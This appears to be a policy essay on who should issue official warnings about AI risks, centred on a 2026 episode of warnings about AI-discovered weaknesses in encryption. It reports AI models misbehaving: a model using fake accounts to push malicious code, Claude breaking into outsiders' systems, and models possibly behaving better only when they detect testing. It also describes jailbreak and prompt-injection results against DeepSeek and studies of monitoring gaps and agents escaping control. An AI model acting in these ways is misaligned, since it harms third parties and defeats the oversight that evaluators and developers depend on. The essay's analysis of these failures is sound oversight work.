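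The institute published its own incident report on 4 August 2026, although its decision to leave the internet connected had contributed to the incident. That is some evidence that a public body will speak even when the news embarrasses both itself and a company it depends on. In October the institute and Anthropic each published a further analysis. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because they had realised they were being tested. The difference matters for judging whether the danger has passed, and if the institute had been forbidden to publish, the public would have heard only Anthropic's explanation.

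Full access would create a security risk. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, and whoever holds a copy has to protect it from foreign spies. The memo expressed doubt that any existing data centre was secure enough, and concluded that CAISI could not safely host the models without a new one. Private evaluators have the same problem on a smaller scale. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive, according to METR's *Updates*.

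Governments also know things that developers do not. Hersman points out that companies need classified intelligence about who is trying to build weapons, and how, to tell a dangerous request from a student's question. The law sometimes discourages companies from sharing what they find. A laboratory that sends a finding about weapons to the wrong recipient may break export controls, so its lawyers may advise it to tell nobody. Hersman would protect companies that share in good faith and forbid the government to use what they share to punish them. Companies would probably be more candid under that rule, but the office that receives their reports could not also enforce the law. A single agency that collected evidence, issued warnings and fined offenders would learn less.

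### What the public does not see

Even when an outsider gets in, most of what it learns may stay inside. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented example.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed Anthropic's February report. The report relied substantially on evidence that outsiders could not see, including Anthropic's own research tests and its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its work. Outsiders therefore could not fully check the report, even though METR had no redactions to comment on.

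The next report, in August, put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that act on aims their developers did not intend) at "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report for METR using only its internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that the company was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

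In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees access close to that of its own staff, with company laptops and desks. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company gave up its veto but could still require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction but may not reveal the redacted material.

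On 5 November, METR published the first result, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which bears on how soon more dangerous models will arrive. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

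One difference between the public and private texts did come out. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's private estimate was just under two. Anthropic added in the private report that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public statement was true, but it would also have been true at a factor of 1.2, when a year's research takes ten months instead of the roughly six it takes at 1.97.

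METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this risk in mid-July. Anthropic and METR had read the same private evidence and disagreed about whether the warning should have been triggered.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, objects to relying on verdicts of this kind. She argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young to have settled methods for measuring the risk, so an evaluator's approval cannot mean what an accountant's does. She thinks other researchers have to see the evidence and argue about it before anyone can write sensible standards. Anthropic answers that it cannot publish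 everything, since some of the information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Both have a point, and a government agency would face the same conflict because it would receive the same trade secrets under the same duty of confidence.

Weather services have rarely had to withhold information. Nobody loses money when they publish a barometer reading, and nobody is put in more danger, except in wartime, when governments have censored forecasts. These services earned trust largely because anyone could check their forecasts against the weather. An official source of AI warnings would have weaker grounds for asking people to trust it, and it would be worth giving it a legal right to say when it has left out something important.

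### A developer warning about its own product

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, it was warning the public about its own product. Such a warning also advertises the model, so outsiders had reason to look for confirmation.

The UK AI Security Institute tested the model that month and found that it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which no earlier model had managed. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, against a network with nobody defending it. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not establish much practical gain in finding them.

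The hospital's IT manager would respond differently depending on which half of the warning was right. If AI models have become better at exploiting known flaws, she should install updates sooner. If they have become better at finding unknown flaws, she should also assume that an intruder will get in and limit what the intruder could reach. Anthropic's warning was sound on the first point and unproven on the second, and an outsider took two months to establish that.

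Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has cited the Mythos delay as a safety measure that cost the company money. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the delay and the other steps on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks that in several cases the company was forced to act by other considerations that the public could not see.

Anthropic was less forthcoming about a fault. It wrote to Congress that the cases of Claude breaking into outsiders' systems were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The company later backed away from that explanation, and Amodei conceded that it could have handled the matter better. Both episodes are what one would expect from a developer's incentives.

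In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and admitted to an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several other alarming admissions, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources, and notes that Anthropic did not have to disclose such things. But the report is 186 pages long, and a developer can be candid in a document that almost nobody will read and still leave the public unwarned.

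### A government judging a rival country's product

A public agency has no products to sell, but its government may have commercial or political interests. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary renamed the AI Safety Institute and gave it new duties, including assessing the AI systems of America's adversaries and defending American technology against foreign regulation. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House told the renamed institute to study whether Chinese models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's views.

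At the end of September, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The DeepSeek models performed worse, especially at software engineering and cybersecurity. When researchers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the announcement to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted.

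Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, replied in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI had found no hidden spyware or data theft, although many readers would infer both from its talk of security risks. Anyone who runs the models on their own computer sends nothing to China. He also thought it unfair to treat weak safeguards as a national security threat, since users can remove the safeguards from almost any model they can download.

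Several things count in CAISI's favour. It ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models on its own machines, so its results describe the models and not DeepSeek's website, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat most of the tests. The American models it used for comparison included one that people can download, so it was not simply comparing open models with closed ones. CAISI later called Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, China's most capable model at the time of release, though still behind the American leaders. This suggests that CAISI is not obliged to dismiss Chinese models.

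I worry less about the measurements than about which ones the public sees. That same month, OpenAI revealed that CAISI had found two serious weaknesses in its ChatGPT Agent, which an attacker could have used to take control of the agent's computer. CAISI had told OpenAI privately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within a business day. That was the right way to treat a company that responds to such reports. But if an agency sends its findings about domestic models privately to the developer and publishes its findings about foreign ones under a minister's name, the public record will make foreign models look worse than they are, even if everything in it is accurate.

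### A state with a reason to keep quiet

Intelligence agencies collect software flaws because they can use them to spy. When an American agency finds one, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep it for their own use. The process dates from about 2010, and the White House published its rules in November 2017. A board from the intelligence agencies, the military, the police and civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury weighs how many people use the software, how likely an enemy is to find the flaw, and what spies could learn by exploiting it. The NSA, which finds many of the flaws, runs the board's secretariat.

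The White House published the rules after criminals used a stolen NSA tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware in May 2017. The NSA had discovered a flaw in how Windows computers share files and built the tool, called EternalBlue, to exploit it. Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg reported in The Washington Post in May 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years, and former officials told them that the intelligence it produced was extraordinary. After the theft, the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. WannaCry then spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments.

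The NSA did warn Microsoft in the end, and everyone who installed the March update was safe from the tool. But nothing in Microsoft's notice indicated that a thief already had a working attack. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, as it does many others, so a hospital with a backlog of updates had no way to know that this one was more urgent than the rest.

Defenders of the process can fairly say that EternalBlue was an exception. The NSA has said it historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The government's first public count, for 2023, listed 39 disclosures but not the number of flaws the government kept, so outsiders cannot work out the share disclosed that year.

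An official source of AI warnings would have the same conflict if it sat inside an intelligence agency or relied on one. The NSA has the expertise and already leads the government's classified testing of AI models. As those models find more flaws, it will more often have to choose between warning and keeping quiet, as it did with encryption in December 2026. If the NSA also had the exclusive right to warn, a researcher who independently found the next EternalBlue could not legally alert the public while the agency was still using it.

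### Evaluators who need an invitation

Private evaluators have no intelligence sources to protect, but they have donors and get access to models from AI companies. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise cost it a great deal. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and they committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

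Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in the same building as some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also had only about 35 employees to monitor a company of thousands, and Anthropic could end its access at will. Amodei had offered bank examiners as a comparison, but they work for the government, and the bank cannot make them leave.

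Gyges also traces some of METR's money back to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, through a $10 million grant from a RAND Corporation programme. Coefficient Giving's main backers have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there and is married to Anthropic's president. Gyges admits having no proof that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR.

The objection about revocable access is the hardest to answer. The one about numbers is weaker, because a few people with good access can find a lot. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and discovered several new weaknesses. The social ties do not seem to have softened METR's published work, which disputed whether Anthropic had crossed a warning threshold and told readers that most of its best evidence was missing. But outsiders cannot see findings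 that an evaluator decided not to press.

METR has also gained more access through voluntary cooperation than any government institute has through legal powers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside companies might escape control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part and gave METR non-public information. A company that refused would have stood out, but that pressure works best while the results are mild. A developer that expected a damning report could decline next time.

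Epoch AI depends less on access, because it works mostly with public models, but more on a few donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. Its Mythos review still gave Anthropic a mixed verdict. Epoch AI was harmed more by its earlier handling of FrontierMath, its mathematics test for AI models. OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems, but Epoch AI did not make this public until December 2024, when OpenAI was announcing a record score on it. Epoch AI apologised for not being more open. The score may have been fair, but people who had trusted the test felt deceived.

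### Insiders

Employees know things that regulators and evaluators don't think to ask about. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, then urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies.

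A resignation is hard to dismiss as marketing because the person gives up a job, but it makes a poor warning. Public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon left, yet hospitals and water companies had nothing new to act on that week. Former employees usually still owe their employer confidentiality, so they can say they are worried more easily than they can show why. They also lose access to new internal information when they leave. If everyone followed Bengio's advice, the next alarming test result would go to someone less likely to be worried by it.

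Some AI company employees speak publicly about the risks while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% while judging current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By contrast, departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, until it dropped that term from its exit agreements in 2024 after journalists exposed it. California's SB 53 now protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager with the power to act, but not those who go to the press. Egan and colleagues want Congress to pass stronger protection.

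### What protects an official who warns

A warning body is easier to trust if politicians cannot quietly change its job, if it has published its criteria for issuing warnings, if its staff can contradict their superiors without losing their posts, and if it can demand the information it needs. The table compares national weather services with the three main public bodies that examine AI models.

| Safeguard | National weather services | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
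|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate in law | Common | No | No | Yes |
| Published criteria for public warnings | Common | No | No | No |
| Protection for staff | Civil service rules; in the US, a scientific integrity policy as well | Civil service rules | Civil service rules | EU staff rules |
| Power to demand information | Seldom needed | No | No | Yes |

Published warning criteria protect the weather services' independence more than any statute does. If a storm meets the criteria for a hurricane warning, a minister who wants to stop the warning has to ask a forecaster to break a public rule. An AI institute with no published criteria can withhold a warning without breaking any rule.

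Staff who speak publicly are less protected than they appear to be, even in weather forecasting. On 1 September 2019 President Trump wrote on Twitter that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit Alabama, among other states, harder than expected. The National Weather Service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, soon wrote, correctly, that the storm would not affect the state. Five days later NOAA put out an unsigned statement criticising the Birmingham office for speaking in absolute terms. An independent panel found in 2020 that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated the agency's scientific integrity policy. In 2025 the Senate confirmed him as the agency's permanent head.

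People in Alabama got the right forecast that day because a local office could publish without Washington's approval, which the Weather Bureau's local officials could not do in 1900. The integrity policy worked only afterwards, and it did not end anyone's career. CAISI is in the same department as NOAA, but it has no local offices and no legal duty to warn.

Only the EU AI Office can make a developer hand over information. Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors, described it as the first regulator with binding enforcement authority over the most advanced AI, from 2 August 2026. It can require documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and fine a company that refuses. A panel of independent scientists can send a formal alert about a dangerous model, but the alert goes to the Office and not to the public. The AI Act also requires officials to protect the trade secrets they come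 across. An EU official could learn of a danger that CAISI would never hear about and have no duty to tell the hospital.

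## A test case: the encryption warnings of November and December 2026

American officials heard about the possible threat to encryption months before the public did. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption, according to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026). The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The public received its first official warning on 2 December, after a week of rumours, and three days later a US official assured reporters that the world was not ending.

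Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. The kind that protects most websites and bank logins, mainly RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to solve. A large quantum computer, which uses the effects of quantum physics to calculate, could break both. Nobody has built one that large, but governments have prepared for it with post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, has published standards for it since 2024. The two relevant here use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

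Much of the confusion came from mixing up two separate sets of discoveries by the AI companies. Anthropic found and published a theoretical weakness in lattices, on which future encryption will depend. Anthropic and OpenAI also each found weaknesses in encryption that people use today, and kept the details secret.

### 26 to 29 November: rumours

On 16 November Anthropic sent its lattice results to several outside cryptographers, who later published an assessment as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Anthropic also showed the results to the US government before publishing them. These notices stayed confidential for ten days.

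On 26 November *Nature* published a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough in cryptography. Someone then posted a cryptic message on X linking to a new website, where the review group listed its eminent members and promised a statement. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) points out the irony that people took the group's existence as evidence of a catastrophe, when the cryptographers had formed it to give calm advice.

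According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), rumours also spread that AI was close to settling P versus NP. This is the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answer they can quickly check. If they can, most encryption might be breakable in principle, although Knodel notes that the danger would depend on how efficient the solutions were. The people spreading the rumours showed no evidence, and the cryptographers who had seen Anthropic's results were still waiting for the company to publish.

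### 30 November: the lattice papers

Anthropic released its papers on Monday 30 November. The most prominent result was a new way for a quantum computer to attack certain lattice problems. According to ABC News' *Do not ignore this* (2026), the company wrote that its findings had no practical consequences for today's security systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", the type used in NIST's two standards.

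The outside cryptographers published their view the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes an attack that needs a large quantum computer. Against the current standards, it would also take vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. The result matters in the long run because, if engineers scaled the standards up in a certain way, protection against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The group expected researchers to improve the attack. It advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, to choose the highest security level their systems could support, and to combine methods based on different mathematics.

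No other message that week came with as much evidence. Anthropic had released the mathematics, independent experts had had two weeks to study it, and IT departments could find out what to do. Even so, some security specialists complained that quantum computers were years away and that RSA was unaffected (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*).

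The same Monday, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI had recently paused work on potential breakthroughs in cryptography. Experts' verdict on the published results could not settle worries about unpublished ones.

### 2 December: two messages from one agency

In a press release on Wednesday, the NSA told owners, operators and suppliers of "national security systems", the government's classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some systems now in use, and called this, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". It added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later, according to the Associated Press report *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (ABC News, 2026).

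That same day, the NSA also signed a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cyber office. In it, the three bodies judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question, but they asked industry to upgrade quickly.

Both messages can be true. A large organisation needs years to replace its encryption, so it may have to start immediately even if nobody can break its current encryption yet. A spy who records a hospital's traffic today might be able to read it in 2032, when patients will still want their records private. But the joint statement mainly cited the rapid evolution of AI as the reason for haste. The more concrete reason, that adversaries were already storing data, appeared in the press release for the operators of military networks.

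In accompanying guidance, the NSA told those operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not describe these methods as broken, and that none of them is approved for national security systems anyway. But according to Sabin's *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (2026), the agency would not identify the affected algorithms, so people searched the list for clues. Tangermann (2026) published an article headlined *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, though the agency had not said this.

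Late that day Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle said they "strongly support" the government's guidance. Their statement contained no new evidence. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, wrote on X that his company had received a briefing, that the matter was a "big deal" and that he could not give all the details yet. He told people they were not doomed and had time, but advised them to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was affected. In a post he later deleted, he suggested that the findings were worse than a break of one common form of RSA.

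Prince may have meant only to prompt companies to act. But his readers could not check what he had seen, and his company sells security services. Its shares rose by more than ten per cent.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre combined urgency and reassurance in a single statement and made clear whom each part was for. Its head, Richard Horne, urged organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated technology to speed up, and recommended "a measured approach" for most other users, as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

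### 3 and 4 December: NIST, the markets and the reported pause

Most American hospitals and banks follow NIST's standards, not the NSA's rules for military networks. NIST (2026) posted a statement at 5:33 on Thursday afternoon. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security expert Christopher Soghoian (2026) reports that the institute remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's research. NIST told organisations to speed up their transition and promised earlier dates for retiring older methods. The statement named no algorithms and did not seem to address the secret findings. Soghoian could not find a link to it on NIST's home page or news pages.

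By then, cryptocurrencies had lost about $200 billion in value within 24 hours, according to Sabin (2026) in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, while shares in cybersecurity companies had risen. Sabin also notes that bitcoin had fallen more than 40% since 4 September. The rumours started almost three months after that date, so they can explain only part of the fall. Selling was not necessarily foolish, because owners prove that they own cryptocurrency with the same kind of mathematics that the NSA had told its operators to remove, and no owner can upgrade the whole currency alone.

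On Thursday The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA had made the request weeks earlier, before the rumours began. Neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request.

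Experts meanwhile filled the gap with their own interpretations, which Soghoian collected on Friday. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the upgrade a strategic priority, not an emergency. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged and inferred which family the secret finding might affect. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one widely used standard was broken, though he warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. All three were qualified to judge, but at most one or two of them can have known much about the finding itself.

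### 5 and 6 December: coordinated reassurance

On Saturday, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, the companies' fullest account. The companies said their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, promptly reported them to the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They said the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

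They also announced that they were moving up their own migration, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Outsiders can learn more from this decision than from the adjectives used to describe the threat. People who know the undisclosed details are spending money to finish within months, which suggests that the problem is serious but would not empty bank accounts within days.

The government coordinated its message with the companies'. The White House circulated their statement along with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. An unnamed US official told Caputo and colleagues, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

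On Sunday, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and giving itself a first look at significant findings. The report, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), attributed this to two unnamed people. They also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research at the NSA's request. In their Saturday statement, the companies had not mentioned a pause, and had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

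### Restricted notices that did not stay restricted

Anthropic disclosed its lattice results much as security researchers disclose software flaws. It first sent a restricted notice to the government and a few experts. Two weeks later it published the findings with an independent opinion, so the public could see what the experts had seen.

The other findings remained restricted for months, while the group that knew about them grew to include government agencies and at least one outside company. Anyone briefed could reveal that a secret existed without revealing what it was. Prince did this, and the NSA did too, more carefully. These disclosures gave people reason to be frightened but not enough information to decide what to do first.

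The official warnings did contain advice that a hospital could follow. The NSA told operators to list the encryption they used, identify equipment that they could not update, and make future replacements easier. But a hospital may have hundreds of devices and suppliers and a small IT staff. If the weakness affects just one family of encryption methods, the manager ought to start with the machines that use it. Without knowing which family that is, she may spend the first month on the wrong machines. Soghoian feared a rushed upgrade across the economy, with little of the planning and testing that went into repairing computers before the year 2000. Hurried changes can also take down important systems.

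### What a single source would have changed

The United States already had an official source in the weakest sense, since several bodies had a duty to issue this kind of advice or an established role in issuing it. None had the exclusive right to do so. The table gives a hypothetical account of what would have happened if the NSA had held that right and everything else had been the same.

| Confusion | Effect of an exclusive right to warn |
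|---|---|
| Rumours in late November that AI was about to break encryption | Little. Anonymous users and journalists were speculating, and the NSA had chosen to say nothing. |
| Urgent and reassuring messages on 2 December | None. The NSA signed both. |
| Prince's posts | It would probably have prevented them, at the price of silencing a briefed expert even if he was right. |
| Rival guesses about the affected algorithms | It would have deterred experts who post under their own names, and left the guessing to people who don't. |
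| Mixing up the published and unpublished findings | Little, unless the NSA had chosen to explain the difference. |
| NIST's brief and late statement | It would have removed one unclear message without giving hospitals a better one. |

If an agency had promised to speak by a fixed date, companies and experts might have waited more patiently, without anyone having to be silenced. A single spokesperson for the NSA, CISA and NIST could also have combined their messages, as Horne did in Britain. The clearest gains would have come from better coordination among officials and a duty to explain themselves.

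A ban on unofficial warnings would have had a definite drawback. Under a strict version, Anthropic might have needed permission to say it had less confidence in NIST's lattice standards. The cryptographers' assessment was mostly reassuring, so the ban would perhaps have allowed it, but nobody would have had any published findings to assess. The pause would have been even easier to hide, because Americans learned of it from journalists quoting unnamed people, and the officials and companies involved had told them nothing.

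If the NSA could control the research, it would not need an exclusive right to warn. Seeing every significant finding first would make it the single collector of evidence, and requiring clearances would limit who could work on the problem. Reuters' sources worried that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work once the government classified it. The agency would then be in a stronger position than the Royal Society's committee of 1867, which could withhold its storm readings but could not stop others from taking their own.

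There are good reasons to involve the NSA. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the leading models and handle an encryption crisis, and intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees what in this field. But Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months so far, when by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind.

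Breaking codes is also part of the NSA's job. If it had already known of these weaknesses and used them, it would have had a reason to delay the warning, though Soghoian does not claim to know that this happened. He thinks the government's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics itself. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than the companies had expected, which is some evidence against a delay.

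### Crying wolf

Sabin describes a cycle in which rumours of a terrible AI discovery spread, executives and influencers amplify them, and officials then explain that things are not so bad. She gives an example from October, when bugs in PHP, a scripting language that many websites use, set off fears that the internet would go offline but proved much harder to exploit than early warnings had suggested. She worries that the next warning could be as serious as it sounds and that fewer people will believe it.

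The charge fits the rumours better than it fits the NSA. The companies confirmed on Saturday that the weaknesses were real, so the agency's warning was not a false alarm, and nobody at the agency had claimed that criminals could read people's bank details. But the public may not distinguish between the NSA, the chief executive of Cloudflare and an anonymous user of X. If people blame "AI warnings" in general, a reckless source will reduce trust in careful ones too. The research on false alarms is too mixed to predict by how much, but the Indian farmers who stopped answering calls after a wrong forecast are a reason to take the worry seriously.

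Zack Korman, who runs a security start-up, asked Sabin to imagine a natural disaster in which the government gave one message and someone who works with the government gave another. He thought the result would be chaos. Swiss forecasters contradict one another about storms fairly often, with modest effects on what people say they would do. But bitcoin holders could not check the encryption warnings the next day, as the Swiss can check a storm forecast.

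### The case for waiting

Knodel thinks everyone should have waited quietly for Anthropic's papers. Cryptographers expect encryption methods to fail eventually and plan replacements years ahead, so waiting a few days would have done almost no harm. She is surely right about the lattice results, because the danger was far off and the experts had set a date to speak.

Waiting is harder to justify for weaknesses in encryption that people already use, though the argument for secrecy is also stronger. A software company can fix a flaw with an update, but when an encryption algorithm is weak, every affected system must switch to a different method. An attacker who learned the technique could use it against any system that had not yet switched. The companies therefore had good reason to withhold their methods, and even naming the affected algorithm could help a rival find the weakness.

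However, withholding the name achieved less than it seems. The NSA's list let a skilled reader such as Valsorda make an informed guess at it, and a foreign intelligence agency can presumably guess as well as he can, but most hospital staff cannot. Delay also does harm if adversaries are storing traffic, because every month on weak encryption adds to what they may eventually read. A hospital told in September could have prevented some of that exposure if it had acted.

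### What was still unknown on 6 December

Anthropic and OpenAI had confirmed that the weaknesses existed, but outsiders could not answer several basic questions.

- Which standards did the findings affect? Neither the companies nor the government had named them, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, notes that they had not said whether the findings only weakened the mathematical assumptions or cracked them completely.
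- When did the companies make their discoveries, and how soon did they report them? They wrote "promptly" and gave no dates.
- Had the NSA, or anyone abroad, found the same weaknesses earlier?
- Did every company pause its research? Reuters' sources said that all three had, while VandeHei thought it unclear.
- Would the NSA's proposals become binding rules, and who would enforce them? Reuters could not establish either.
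- How much of the fall in cryptocurrency prices came from the warnings?

NIST had promised new retirement dates "soon". A hospital planning its upgrade would find a date for each older encryption method more useful than anything officials had published that week.

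## Ways to combine one official source with many others

American officials and AI companies coordinated their encryption warnings only after a week of rumours. People in other fields have had longer to work out how an official body and its rivals can share the job of warning. Their arrangements fall between giving one body the exclusive right to warn and leaving warnings to open competition. Each arrangement has failed at some point, usually in a way that an AI version could repeat.

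### One list, many contributors

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme publishes a single list of software flaws to which hundreds of organisations contribute. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, started it in 1999 because security companies were giving different names to the same flaw. MITRE still runs the list under a contract that CISA funds.

KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) explains that MITRE authorises other organisations to number new flaws. Many are software companies that number the flaws in their own products, and others are government bodies or firms that handle researchers' reports. The programme controls only the numbers, so a researcher who thinks Microsoft has underrated a flaw can publish her own analysis under Microsoft's number, and readers will know that both are discussing the same flaw.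 Separate numbers might have helped in the encryption affair, when many people confused Anthropic's published lattice result with the weaknesses that the companies kept secret.

No law requires anyone to use the CVE list, but by 2025 almost everyone depended on it. On 15 April that year, MITRE warned that its government contract to run the list would expire the next day. Existing records would stay online, but no new ones would be added. The government had paid about $40 million for the work the year before. CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The next morning the programme's board announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to continue the work, citing long-standing concerns about the "sustainability and neutrality" of a global resource with one government sponsor. A list can therefore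 become a monopoly, with a monopoly's weaknesses, even without legal protection.

The CVE programme's funding now looks safer. Brumfield reports in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract to remove the expiry date that caused the panic, and that the programme appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June, in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, that an amendment planned for the 2027 defence bill would write CISA's role into law. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A law would make the list harder for the US government to abandon, but other countries would still depend on Congress.

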